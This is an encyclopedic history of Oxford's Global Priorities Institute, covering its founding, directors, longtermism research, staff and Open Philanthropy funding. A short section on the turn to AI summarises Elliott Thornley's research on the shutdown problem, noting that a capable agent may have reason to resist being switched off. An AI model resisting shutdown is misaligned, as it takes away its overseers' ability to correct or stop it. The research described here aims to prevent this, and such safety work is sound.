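# The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, 2018 to 2025

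## What was the Global Priorities Institute, and why was it founded inside a university?

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute in the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy that studied how to do the most good with limited resources. Its research covered philosophy and economics, and in later years psychology as well. It opened in January 2018 under the philosopher Hilary Greaves. It closed at the end of July 2025, according to *History of GPI*, the closing notice on its website.

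The institute grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of helping others and then acts on them. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity behind the movement's conferences and local groups, described its mission in *Fundraising for 2017* as building a worldwide community of people who make helping others a core part of their lives. Members give to charities, choose careers and sometimes advise governments with that aim, but they all find it very hard to compare the possible uses of their money and time.

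### The questions GPI took on

Global priorities research is academic work on that difficulty. In its report on the academic year 2018–19, the Global Priorities Institute defined the field by the question of what someone should do with a given amount of resources, insofar as the aim is to do the most good. This definition leaves open whether anyone has a duty to do the most good, which moral philosophers had long debated. Greaves told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*, that she found that question somewhat over-discussed. She wanted to work on what follows for people who already have the aim.

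A donor might have to choose between saving one child from malaria this year and paying for work that might avert a pandemic some centuries from now. Michelle Hutchinson, who handled the practical side of founding GPI, gave this example in a podcast interview, *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world* (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017). The obvious way to compare the options is to multiply each one's chance of success by what is at stake. If, to use invented numbers, the second donation had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a pandemic that would kill a billion people, it would save a thousand lives on average, compared with one for the malaria donation.

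Hutchinson argued that the malaria side of such a calculation is incomplete, because saving a life today also has effects for centuries. The child may grow up and have children, which makes the population permanently larger. Or the parents might have had another child if this one had died, in which case saving this one adds nobody in the long run. A fair comparison has to include the distant effects of both donations. The pandemic side is also difficult, because nobody knows how to measure a one-in-a-million chance of that kind, and it is not obvious that tiny chances of enormous benefits should determine what anyone does. GPI's researchers worked on the second of these problems in their first year.

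Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter greatly. Strong longtermism is the view that they matter most. Greaves and her GPI colleague William MacAskill defined the strong view more precisely as the claim that, in a wide class of decisions, the option that is best *ex ante* (judged on what one can know beforehand) lies within a fairly small set of options whose *ex ante* effects on the very long-run future are best. If that is right, one can often ignore short-run effects when choosing. GPI used the labels loosely in its early documents. In an update from late 2018, it used "longtermism" for the claim that long-run effects primarily determine an action's moral value, which is the strong view.

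### From plan to institute

The first public announcement of the institute came in July 2016, about eighteen months before it existed. In *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2016) explained that he was taking over as the centre's chief executive and that Hutchinson would stop running Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. She would instead help set up an "Oxford Institute for Effective Altruism". Greaves would be its research director and Hutchinson, who had an Oxford doctorate in applied ethics, on prioritisation and global health, would be its operations director. MacAskill hoped the institute would start in October 2017 if the grant applications succeeded.

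By the end of 2016 the team had submitted four applications. One had failed, one looked likely to succeed, and the team had not heard back about the other two. The team planned to hire two or three postdoctoral researchers, including at least one philosopher and one economist. Meanwhile, it had to persuade various parts of the university to support the proposal, which Hutchinson later estimated involved around seven committees.

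The founders dropped "effective altruism" from the institute's name. Hutchinson said that Oxford was happy with the change but that the founders had their own reasons for it. To newcomers, the term suggests individuals deciding where to donate or which coffee to buy, and the founders wanted to address governments and international bodies too. Hutchinson also wanted a name that would last a hundred years, though GPI lasted less than eight. The founders worried that the young movement might one day rename itself and that an institute inside Oxford could not easily do the same.

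October 2017 passed without GPI becoming a distinct entity within the university. It still wasn't one in December, although by then it had a research agenda, job adverts and a director. Greaves's official employer was still the Future of Humanity Institute, an older body in the same faculty, and Hutchinson complained that it was tricky to hire people for an institute the university did not yet acknowledge.

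On her home page, Greaves lists herself as founding director from 2017 to 2022, although GPI became an institute only in January 2018. She seems to be counting the months when she did the job before the university formally created the institute, since Hutchinson was already calling her the director in December 2017.

GPI gained formal status in January 2018, a year and a half after the announcement of July 2016, which fits Hutchinson's recollection of less than two years from idea to institute. The public launch followed in the spring. The faculty's notice, the University of Oxford's *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018), is dated 6 April and thanks the donors Luke Ding, Shamil Chandaria and the Open Philanthropy Project. GPI had already held its inaugural lecture on 22 February, when the economist Yew-Kwang Ng spoke on global extinction and animal welfare as two priorities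 for effective altruism, according to OxTalks, the university's events listing.

### Two aims

In the University of Oxford's launch statement, Greaves described GPI's vision as "a world in which global priorities are routinely set by using evidence and reason". The aim was to determine what does the most good in as impartial and cosmopolitan a sense as possible, regardless of a person's nationality or closeness to the decision-maker. GPI's role was to conduct and promote foundational research towards that end.

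GPI's second aim was to make these questions a normal academic subject, one that people with no connection to the institute would publish on and teach. Hutchinson expected to add only two or three researchers a year and then to help other universities start their own centres. To judge whether this was working, she planned to track how many papers other people published in response to GPI's.

GPI never quite settled what "a normal academic subject" meant. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, its assistant director, said in a 2020 talk that colleagues sometimes debated whether they were trying to create a new field or just get existing fields to take up neglected questions. His model for a new field was behavioural economics, which grew up between economics and psychology and became influential with policymakers. For the second approach, his model was impact evaluation, the study of whether aid projects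 work. Academics laid its foundations, but much of the research now happens outside academia.

### The case for a university

Why did the institute's founders go through seven committees to set it up inside a university, when a charity can also hire philosophers and the Centre for Effective Altruism already had a small research team?

GPI was founded inside a university in large part to help it recruit researchers. Many of the people best able to do this research are academics, and Hutchinson said that someone who leaves academia may find it very difficult to get a top professorship later. She had met talented researchers who would work for GPI only because a post there kept their other academic options open. An established professor doing good work on a less important topic might switch topics, but only for a proper academic post.

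Another reason was influence. Governments and journalists consult academics as experts, and academics teach future leaders. Greaves noted that students at the time mostly encountered effective altruism through websites, student societies and pub conversations, and hardly ever in their courses. Lecturers build a syllabus from good academic literature, and there was very little on these questions. If GPI and others wrote it, lecturers could teach it, and Greaves thought that a more rigorous treatment would also win over some of the students who had heard the ideas and rejected them. This seems the strongest of the arguments, because a think tank's reports would be a poor substitute for journal articles on a syllabus.

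Hutchinson also worried about what happens to movements that ignore academia. Her examples were cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology. Both attracted press attention before much of the scientific work existed, and their enthusiasts dismissed researchers in neighbouring fields. Cryobiologists and chemists tended to shut them out, and neither movement grew much. Effective altruists had also needed quick answers, so they had reasoned somewhat shallowly, and they had then received a lot of attention. People who had spent decades on similar problems could easily resent this.

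Her favourite precedent was neoliberalism, the free-market school of thought that had a poor reputation in the 1940s and 1950s but dominated economic policy by the 1980s. She attributed this partly to a deliberate effort to build up the ideas within academia, where critics could attack them from every side and future leaders would learn them. She was recommending this method, not neoliberalism itself. Kerry Vaughan's *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals* tells the story at greater length. Friedrich Hayek, the movement's chief strategist, advised a would-be politician to stay out of politics and first reach "the intellectuals, the teachers and writers". When Hayek moved to the University of Chicago in 1950, an outside foundation paid his salary. GPI's arrangement was fairly similar, with sympathetic donors paying for posts at a prestigious university.

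I am tempted to say that Hutchinson relied too heavily on the precedent, though her sources are already cautious.

Vaughan warns that successful movements rewrite their own histories, and gives luck a large role in the neoliberals' success because inflation and unemployment together discredited the dominant economics of the 1970s at the right moment. The neoliberals also had business backing and, eventually, about 400 think tanks. openDemocracy's *We can't be content with running alternative coffee shops* argues that Hayek and his allies developed their ideas mostly outside universities, with exceptions such as Chicago and Virginia, because they regarded much of academia as a lost cause. If so, this history supports founding a think tank at least as well as it supports founding an institute at Oxford.

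### What it cost to be inside

Oxford would not let the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) hire anyone until it had the money for the whole contract. A charity can hire someone and keep fundraising, but a permanent university post needs an endowment whose interest covers the salary indefinitely, which Hutchinson put at around £5 million. The four-year research fellowships that GPI advertised in late 2017 paid about £32,000 to £33,500 a year, or roughly £130,000 over the term. On top of salaries, the university charged a flat fee for libraries and administration, and sometimes added indirect costs of between half and nearly all of the salary. Hutchinson expected donors to object to this, especially effective altruist donors, since they could fund similar research at a charity for less.

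The administration was also slow. Hutchinson complained that there were too many rules and that nobody knew all of them. Even a job advert needed several levels of approval. Every Oxford institute must belong to a faculty, and GPI's place in philosophy made it harder to recruit economists, who wanted to be in the economics department. Being at Oxford didn't bring in much conventional research money either. Hutchinson won only small academic grants, and found that applicants could wait about a year for the funds and often got no explanation when they were rejected.

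The more serious objection is that academics' careers depend on publishing in top journals, and the questions that matter most to a donor or a minister may be too applied, or span too many disciplines, to be published there. GPI's founders did not dispute this. Hutchinson told Wiblin and colleagues that many of the topics GPI cared about could be rather difficult to publish in the best journals. Greaves thought the pressure was worst in economics, and she advised doctoral students set on an academic career to largely prioritise prestige and avoid very applied work.

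GPI required researchers to spend at least half their time on its agenda and let them spend the rest on anything, including unrelated papers with better prospects in the top journals. This protected their careers, but meant that up to half of an expensive researcher's time could go to other work. Researchers still faced pressure to publish in top journals when working on GPI's agenda, because the institute measured its success in the short to medium term mainly by how many articles on global priorities it placed there. This was a sensible measure for an institute trying to win over academics, but it gave GPI the same incentive that worried critics of a university base.

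Publication was also slow, and some people in the movement doubted that ideas they already accepted were worth spending years writing up. Greaves agreed that this was a good concern, but said such papers were only part of GPI's work. On many other questions, the researchers were radically unsure of the answer and hoped to find it through careful discussion.

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thought global priorities research needs institutions both inside and outside academia. In his view, some questions, such as the case for strong longtermism, benefit from months or years of drafts and seminars, while others are better handled outside academia. This is a reasonable argument for having one institute like GPI among several organisations of other kinds, but it gives little help to a donor who has to choose between malaria and pandemics this year.

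## Who led the institute, and how did its work change?

Hilary Greaves directed GPI until 2022, and the economist Eva Vivalt took over in early 2023. Vivalt resigned at the end of 2024, and the philosopher Adam Bales became acting director. Under Greaves, the researchers settled on longtermism as their main subject. Under Vivalt, they moved further into psychology and artificial intelligence (AI), and GPI relied more on academics at other universities.

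### A team of philosophers

The first research agenda was broad. In *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (2017), Greaves and MacAskill listed eighteen topics, from farm animal welfare to "mission hedging". A donor might do the latter by buying shares in oil companies, to have more money for fighting climate change if oil does well and the problem is worse. The agenda's mission statement, which GPI soon toned down, included gaining "widespread acceptance of the core tenets of EA throughout academia". That is an awkward aim for a research institute, since the tenets might be wrong. But Greaves and MacAskill also invited papers criticising beliefs that effective altruists held without a rigorous defence.

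The researchers decided in working groups which articles to write. As the Global Priorities Institute (2018) described it, a group would take a topic from the agenda, brainstorm it and list possible articles, ranked by whether other academics would engage with them and whether effective altruists would find them useful. Many of the resulting papers had more than one author, which is fairly unusual in philosophy.

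The institute had seven research topics in 2018, most of them related to longtermism. One group asked whether donors who dislike risk should stick to safe options such as global health. Andreas Mogensen found that the answer depends on what the donors care about. Those who want to be confident of personally making a difference have reason to choose global health, but those who worry about how the whole world turns out may have more reason to support work on preventing extinction, because cautious people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. He thought a dislike of ambiguity, where the probabilities themselves are unclear, might still count against longtermism.

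Another group worked on fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff settle a decision. Teruji Thomas was writing up the findings in late 2018, and he and Nick Beckstead published a journal paper on the subject in 2024. Other groups discussed how donors with different values should coordinate, and how fast an economy should grow if new technologies bring catastrophic risks.

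The Global Priorities Institute's *Introducing GPI's new research agenda* (2019) made longtermism the main focus for at least the next two years. The institute chose it because the idea seemed plausible, would change a great deal if correct, and had received little academic attention. General questions about choosing between causes moved to a second section of the agenda. The institute reported that every researcher had at least one project centrally related to longtermism in the academic year 2018–19.

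Economics was harder to build up, which GPI attributed to its founders being philosophers. At the end of 2019, its research team had no economist with a doctorate. The first two full-time postdoctoral economists, Loren Fryxell and Benjamin Tereick, arrived in autumn 2020, almost three years after GPI opened. By its 2020–21 report, GPI had 15 full-time researchers. It had also spent a year exploring work on political institutions, including how democracies could represent future generations.

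### Lectures, visitors and students

GPI put a lot of effort into people it did not employ. It ran an annual economics lecture in memory of Tony Atkinson and an annual philosophy lecture in memory of Derek Parfit. The economics department co-founded the Atkinson lecture, and Fleurbaey gave the second one, *Valuing (far) future generations* (2019).

Some of the Parfit lecturers questioned ideas that GPI's work relied on. Longtermists need something like the principle that benefits to future generations count as much as benefits to people alive today. In 2022 Jeffrey Sanford Russell discussed the paradoxical consequences of this principle over the very long run. The University of Oxford's *The Parfit Memorial Lectures* lists six speakers between 2019 and 2025 and names the Uehiro Oxford Institute as the new host.

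The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) began a summer programme for graduate students and early-career researchers in 2018. It had 14 participants in 2019 and 26 in 2021, when it was held online because of the pandemic. Each participant worked with a GPI researcher on a new project and presented it at a closing conference. The programme later merged with a fellowship run by the Forethought Foundation, a separate body that supported global priorities research. GPI offered fellows four weeks in Oxford and a £5,000 stipend from Forethought. GPI's workshops reached more people. Three online workshops in 2020–21 drew 118 philosophers and 61 economists from outside GPI.

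The Global Priorities Institute's *Announcing a predoctoral research programme in economics*, from January 2019, offered people who wanted academic careers one or two years in Oxford assisting senior researchers at GPI and in the economics department. This was an inexpensive way to interest more economists, though it would take years for any of them to become professors. GPI also awarded Parfit and Atkinson scholarships to Oxford graduate students from 2019 to 2023 but had none to offer in 2024, according to its *Current job openings*.

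### The argument over strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill first circulated their paper on strong longtermism in 2019. In the revised version, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), they limited the claim to the most important decisions people now face, such as how a society spends its money or how someone chooses a career. They argued that in these decisions, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future (starting about a hundred years from now), and does much more good there than in the near future.

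Greaves and MacAskill compared the good that money can do in each period. For the near future, they used insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treated this as a rough upper limit, but admitted that a more speculative project might do better.

One of Greaves and MacAskill's examples for the far future was asteroid detection. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* cites an estimate by Toby Newberry, who was a Parfit Scholar at GPI, that finding all the remaining asteroids wider than 10 kilometres would cost $1.2 billion and reduce the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years by 1 in 300 billion. Greaves and MacAskill multiplied this reduction by an expected 10²⁴ future lives, which gives about 3.3 trillion lives saved on average. That is roughly 280,000 lives for each $100 spent, which the summary rounds to 300,000. Both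 figures are more than ten million times the number of lives saved by spending $100 on bednets.

The result depends almost entirely on the estimate of 10²⁴ future lives. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, there will be around 10¹⁴ future lives, and by the same arithmetic asteroid detection is about 900 times worse than bednets. The two break even at around 10¹⁷ lives. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, give 10¹⁶ as a typical lower-end estimate, which would make asteroid detection about nine times worse. Pandemic prevention, another of the paper's examples, may do better because there is more risk to remove.

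Greaves and MacAskill answered doubts about the size of the future by pointing out that the expected number of lives is an average over all the possibilities, and the largest ones dominate it. Even a 0.01% credence that biological humans will fill the Milky Way adds about 10³² lives to that average, whatever else one believes. They conceded that the argument might fail without one controversial assumption about how to treat very small probabilities, which is the issue behind the fanaticism problem from 2018.

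David Thorstad, who joined GPI as a postdoctoral philosopher in 2020, challenged the case for longtermism from inside the institute. He argued that strong longtermism holds in far fewer decisions than its supporters think, partly because people are often unaware of the options that would be best for the far future. He then turned to existential risk, the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster. The EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* page lists his August 2022 post on the subject, and the finished paper, *High risk, low reward*, appeared in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in 2023.

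Many people who think reducing existential risk is hugely valuable also think the risk is very high. Thorstad argued that these beliefs are in tension. In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + …, or *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, this is only 4*v*, the value of four centuries. With ten billion lives per century, humanity could expect about 40 billion future lives, far fewer than 10²⁴.

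Now suppose someone removes all of this century's risk. Humanity is certain to get this century's *v* and can then expect another 4*v*, so the total rises from 4*v* to 5*v*. The gain is only *v*, the value of one century. It would be the same at any other level of constant risk, because a lower risk makes the future longer but leaves less danger to remove. A real project would remove only a small fraction of this century's risk, so it would gain even less.

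The main way to avoid this conclusion is to suppose the danger is temporary. If, to use invented numbers, the risk fell to 0.01% per century after this one, surviving this century would be worth 10,000*v*, and removing a 20% risk now would gain 2,000*v*. Some longtermists expect something like this, for instance because they think settling space will make humanity much harder to wipe out. Thorstad called this idea the time of perils hypothesis and found the arguments for it weak.

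Greaves and MacAskill can reply with their point about averages. Someone who gives the temporary-danger story a 1% chance, and otherwise accepts Thorstad's model, still gets an expected gain of about 21*v*. The gain would be far larger with a longer or more populous future. The arithmetic is correct, but the reply again depends on small probabilities of enormous futures. People who are uneasy about that will probably find Thorstad's model the better guide.

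Thorstad later edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Jacob Barrett and Greaves. In January 2022, GPI reported promises of 33 chapters, 29 of them from outside authors. Oxford University Press published the book in 2025. It includes the strong longtermism paper, whose first version appeared six years earlier. In another chapter, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models.

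### Vivalt's plans

Greaves was director until 2022. Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto and already an outside affiliate of GPI, published her plans as incoming director on 26 April 2023. In December 2024 she wrote that she had arrived almost two years earlier, so she probably started in the first months of 2023. It is unclear who ran GPI between the two directors, if there was a gap.

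In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt described five things she wanted more of. One was research on decisions under uncertainty, which GPI already studied but she approached from a different background. In the early 2010s she had compiled estimates of what bednets, deworming drugs and cash transfers achieve, hoping to find the best option for each purpose, but the results varied too much from place to place. She reasoned that if effects are so hard to predict in global development, where there is a lot of evidence, they must be even harder to predict where there is less. Her point was about evidence in general, but it clearly also applies to estimates about the next million years.

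She also wanted more empirical work, since GPI's economists had mostly written theory, and a larger network of economists at other universities. She planned to expand into psychology and to see whether the philosophers and economists could contribute anything useful on AI. Finally, she wanted better mentoring for students and early-career researchers.

GPI had already planned some of this under Greaves. In early 2022, it intended to build links with psychologists, lawyers and historians, and to start a project on long-run forecasting. The larger change was that an empirical economist now led the institute.

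### The turn to AI

According to Vivalt, GPI had made a few hires in both psychology and AI by late 2024. Lucius Caviola, a psychologist, and Brad Saad, a philosopher, joined after mid-2022 and wrote about digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious. GPI's publication list has 22 philosophy papers under the headings of AI risk and digital minds, none dated before 2023. Journals are slow to publish, so some of this work must have started earlier, but there was still a clear shift toward AI.

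Elliott Thornley came to GPI as a Parfit Scholar and stayed as a postdoctoral fellow. He worked on the shutdown problem. An AI agent cannot achieve its goals once it is switched off, so a capable agent may have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposed training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. A delivery robot with such preferences would rather deliver five parcels in two hours than three in the same time. But it would have no preference between working for one hour and working for two, however many parcels it would deliver in each. It would therefore have no reason to spend effort guarding its off switch.

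Having no preference between two options is different from finding them equally good. If the robot found one hour and two hours equally good, adding a single parcel to either option would make it prefer that one, and it would then have a preference about when people switched it off. Thornley's robot would still have no preference after the extra parcel. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete, and many decision theorists regard them as a defect, but Thornley uses them as a safety feature.

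He proved that an agent like this, given some other conditions, maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for any particular length of time. It plans sensibly for running for a short time and for a long time, but does nothing to make either more likely. The proof concerns idealised agents, and developers would still have to train real ones to have these preferences. Thornley and four co-authors addressed this training problem in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*.

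GPI's earlier papers were mostly about which problems deserve money and attention. The shutdown papers are attempts to solve one of those problems directly, which is arguably closer to engineering than to setting priorities.

### Three agendas and an outside network

The Global Priorities Institute (2024) published separate agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology on 29 November. Longtermism, the main focus in 2019, was now one of four sections of the philosophy agenda. The others covered minds and wellbeing (including those of animals and AI systems), the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, and general questions of prioritisation. The economics agenda covered both methodological questions, such as forecasting and cost-effectiveness, and applied subjects, such as growth, population and catastrophic risk. The psychology agenda covered the beliefs and judgments behind decisions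 on AI, pandemics and nuclear conflict.

A forum commenter called jackva objected to the psychology agenda. He argued that decisions about dangerous technologies happen in institutions, so psychology and behavioural science should perhaps make up 5–20% of an effort to understand those decisions, alongside history, political science and economics. Caviola agreed that institutions matter, but replied that people's values and beliefs affect how they behave within them. The objection seems right about the study of such decisions as a whole, but it has less force against a small psychology team that never claimed to cover all of it.

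Another commenter asked how GPI could broaden its scope when money seemed tighter. Vivalt answered on 1 December that the agendas were mainly for researchers outside GPI. She described the economics and psychology teams as "stubs" and said that most of the work GPI supported in those fields took place elsewhere. GPI mostly supported this research through ideas, workshops and discussion, and did not usually pay for it.

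Vivalt argued that if GPI succeeded, most of its impact would have to come from outside the institute because of how universities hire. Departments want variety, so professors who share an interest end up at many different universities and cannot easily move to Oxford. An institute could rely on postdoctoral researchers, but it would then miss most established academics, and its postdocs would eventually become professors elsewhere. Vivalt thought it a sign of maturity that most global priorities research now happened at other institutions. This is close to what Hutchinson had wanted in 2017, when she expected GPI to stay small and help other universities start centres. Vivalt gave no figures, however, so it is hard to judge how much of this outside research would have continued without an institute at Oxford to encourage it.

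In the same reply, Vivalt said that she had resigned for personal reasons and that Bales would be acting director "in the interim". That wording suggests that GPI still expected to find a permanent successor eight months before it closed. Bales had joined GPI as a postdoctoral philosopher in October 2021.

### The last staff list

The final version of the Global Priorities Institute's *Our team* page, from 2025, lists Bales as assistant director and lists no director. The counts below compare that version with a copy from June 2022, in Greaves's last year. They include academics in leadership posts and predoctoral fellows, but not graduate scholars or operations staff.

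| | June 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 10 | 9 |
| Economists | 6 | 5 |
| Psychologists | 0 | 2 |
| All researchers | 16 | 16 |
| Outside affiliates | 10 | 15 |

GPI ended with five economists, one fewer than before Vivalt arrived, and three of the five were predoctoral fellows. Judging her by the 2025 list is a little unfair, because it dates from after her resignation. In April 2023 she said she would be working with the economists Julian Jamison, Benjamin Tereick and Mattie Toma. By 2025 none of them was on the Oxford staff, though Jamison and Toma were affiliates. The number of affiliates grew by five, but the four philosophers among them (Greaves, Barrett, Thorstad and Christian Tarsney) were all former GPI staff. The list would not include Vivalt's looser network of contacts.

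In its closing notice, GPI counted 20 academic workshops and five books among its output. It also listed 14 placements of its predoctoral fellows, including one at Stanford and two each at Chicago and the London School of Economics. GPI's publication list credits Vivalt as staff for an article from 2020, about three years before she became director, so the list includes some work that GPI's people wrote before they worked there.

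## Who paid for the institute, and how closely was it tied to effective altruism?

Donors linked to effective altruism paid for most of GPI's work. The largest by far was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. GPI was legally part of Oxford, but it shared offices, administrative help and several people with the movement's main charity.

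### The launch gifts

GPI opened with more than £4 million in gifts and pledges. According to the University of Oxford, Open Philanthropy gave over £2 million, Luke Ding committed over £1 million and Shamil Chandaria committed £1 million. Ding, who had studied medicine before moving into investing, said he had spent many years trying to work out how best to use his time and money to help others. Chandaria, an investor trained in economics and philosophy, wanted to give the institute long-term stability.

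Ding's money secured several core academic posts, including those of Greaves, MacAskill and Mogensen. Hutchinson had estimated that endowing one permanent post would cost around £5 million, so Ding's gift presumably covered these salaries for some years rather than permanently.

Open Philanthropy paid for three early-career research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visiting researchers and seminars, according to its *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* (2018).

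### Six awards from one donor

Open Philanthropy made five more awards to GPI, the last of them in October 2023.

| Award | Amount | Term | Paid through | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018, with a supplement in August 2019 | $3,112,969 | Five years | Americans for Oxford | General support, including fellows, operations staff and an office |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | Not stated | University of Oxford | General support, mainly more early-career fellows |
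| June 2021 | $3,333,997 | Four years | University of Oxford | General support |
| August 2022 | $2,296,001 | Two years | Not stated | General support |
| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | Not stated | Effective Ventures | Operational costs |
| October 2023 (two grants) | $3,078,461 | Not stated | Effective Ventures and University of Oxford | Operational costs |

The awards add up to about $17.6 million, or roughly $2.3 million for each year that GPI was open. In November 2025, after GPI had closed, Open Philanthropy's grants database listed no awards to it after October 2023. The total may be incomplete, because Open Philanthropy also lists a grant to Oxford for a "New Office for Effective Altruism Organizations", and GPI may have used that office.

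The six awards convert to around £14 million, compared with a little over £2 million from Ding and Chandaria. Open Philanthropy therefore gave nearly nine-tenths of the money from these three donors. Its share of GPI's total income was probably lower. Vivalt wrote in December 2024 that funding was never as concentrated as it appears from the grants list, though she did not name the other funders.

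The award dates are a poor guide to GPI's income in any particular year. Open Philanthropy paid the first grant in annual instalments, so GPI received money even in years without a new award. The June 2021 grant was meant to last until about mid-2025. Because of Oxford's hiring rules, GPI also had to raise a large sum at the start of each four-year fellowship and then spend it slowly.

Some grants paid for costs that GPI had already run up. Effective Ventures, then called the Centre for Effective Altruism, passed on some of the money and kept a separate fund for GPI. The fund held £495,547 in June 2020, according to the charity's *Notes to the Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2021* (2021). Over the next two years the fund received no income, while GPI's move to Trajan House, an Oxford office building, cost more than expected. The charity took £721,892 out of the fund in 2020–21,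 probably to fit out the new office, and GPI then owed its share of the rent and running costs.

Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Notes to the Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) records that the fund was £963,622 in deficit by June 2022. GPI still had reserves, which it kept at the university. Open Philanthropy had awarded GPI more than $6.6 million in 2020 and 2021 and sent that money to the university.

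The deficit disappeared the following year. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) gives the fund's income for 2022–23 as £2,067,189, almost exactly the £2,065,000 that Open Philanthropy awarded in February 2023. If this was the same money, nearly half of it cleared the old deficit. GPI's costs that year took most of the rest, and the fund had only £50,199 left at the end of June 2023. The February award would then have been almost used up within five months, while the four-year grant from 2021 still had two years to run.

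The fund received another £932,564 in 2023–24, perhaps from the October 2023 award. The fund still held £268,159 on 30 June 2025, a month before GPI closed, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). These figures exclude the money GPI held at the university.

### Was the budget shrinking in 2024?

On 30 November 2024, a reader called lilly commented on the Global Priorities Institute's announcement of its new agendas, asking how GPI could broaden its scope on a tighter budget. She had noticed that Open Philanthropy gave GPI about $3 million roughly every six months between August 2022 and October 2023, and then nothing for a year. There had been no Global Priorities Fellowship in 2024, and she had the impression that GPI had stopped hiring postdoctoral researchers.

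Vivalt replied the next day. She agreed that the funding environment was "not as free as it was previously" and said this called for "some recalibration", but she thought the comment was misleading. She said that Open Philanthropy was not the only funder, that grants could support work many years ahead, and that the dates on Open Philanthropy's website did not match when GPI had applied for money or received it.

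The grants list supports her on timing. Thirteen months had passed since the October 2023 award, but the gaps between the awards of April 2020, June 2021 and August 2022 were each fourteen months. Getting three awards in quick succession had been unusual. By the time GPI closed, however, the gap had grown to 21 months.

Vivalt also denied that GPI had skipped the fellowship to save money, describing the saving as a side benefit. She said the programme took up a huge amount of researchers' time, all in one part of the year. The best few participants also benefited far more than the average one, so GPI could run the programme less often, be more selective and keep most of the value. A doctorate in economics commonly takes six years, so GPI would have plenty of time to catch a promising student in a later round.

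This explanation is believable, and lilly accepted it, added a correction to her comment and apologised. Vivalt did not address the point about postdoctoral hiring, although she had said she would not correct every inaccuracy. The exchange therefore shows that money was tighter, but not by how much.

GPI had planned the next fellowship for 15 June to 10 July 2025. Its web page for the programme gives two conflicting dates for the opening of applications, one in autumn or winter 2024 and the other a year later, after the programme would have finished.

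### Forethought

The Forethought Foundation had created the fellowship. GPI mostly brought researchers to Oxford, so MacAskill founded Forethought in 2018 to complement it by supporting academics at other universities. The first fellows received a stipend and could also apply for full funding for their degrees. Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* announces a 2022 cohort that included doctoral students in economics at Amsterdam and MIT. Forethought kept paying the stipends after the fellowship merged with GPI's summer programme.

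Forethought also promised to help GPI more directly, by looking after its visitors, saving its staff time and advising on strategy. Open Philanthropy gave Forethought £278,488 to promote academic research on global priorities. Some of that money may therefore have reached GPI's fellows without appearing among Open Philanthropy's grants to GPI.

Forethought later moved away from this work. EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* dates the foundation from 2018 to 2024 and distinguishes it from Forethought Research, which MacAskill also co-founded. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) instead describes a single project that shifted its focus to the transition to superintelligent AI and became independent in February 2025. Either way, by the time GPI closed, it had lost a partner devoted to global priorities research in general.

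### The charity next door

Effective Ventures is the charity that used to be called the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre continued as one of the charity's projects, alongside others such as Forethought and the careers service 80,000 Hours. GPI was never one of these projects. The charity described GPI as an affiliated organisation with a similar mission, to which it gave advice and occasional grants.

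In practice, GPI and the Centre for Effective Altruism worked closely together. In 2019 the Centre's operations team handled accounting, grants, and legal and immigration paperwork for several organisations, including GPI "to a lesser extent", according to *CEA's 2019 Annual Review*. This must have been useful to GPI, which found Oxford's own administration slow. GPI and the Centre later shared Trajan House.

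Several people also held roles at more than one of these organisations. MacAskill held one of GPI's core posts at its launch, ran Forethought and was a trustee of Effective Ventures until September 2023. Nick Beckstead investigated the 2018 and 2021 grants to GPI for Open Philanthropy, was a trustee of Effective Ventures until August 2023, and wrote the 2024 paper on fanaticism with GPI's Teruji Thomas. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) disclosed that two of its trustees, Claire Zabel and Eli Rose, were Open Philanthropy employees. The charity got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, including £7.1 million of its £12.1 million income in 2024–25.

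These overlaps mean that many of the people who funded, housed and advised GPI already believed in its mission. Sceptical scrutiny had to come from elsewhere, mainly from journals and other academics, and this was one reason for putting the institute in a university. The overlaps don't imply that anyone behaved improperly. Small movements often rely on the same few people, and the charity's trustees had to declare conflicts of interest at every board meeting.

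### Did donors shape the research?

Open Philanthropy described its grants differently over the years. It said it made the 2018 grant because it was interested in supporting effective altruism. In 2021 it said its support was a way to get more people researching humanity's long-run future, and from 2022 it categorized the grants under global catastrophic risks. GPI's research moved in a similar direction, from a broad agenda to longtermism and then towards AI.

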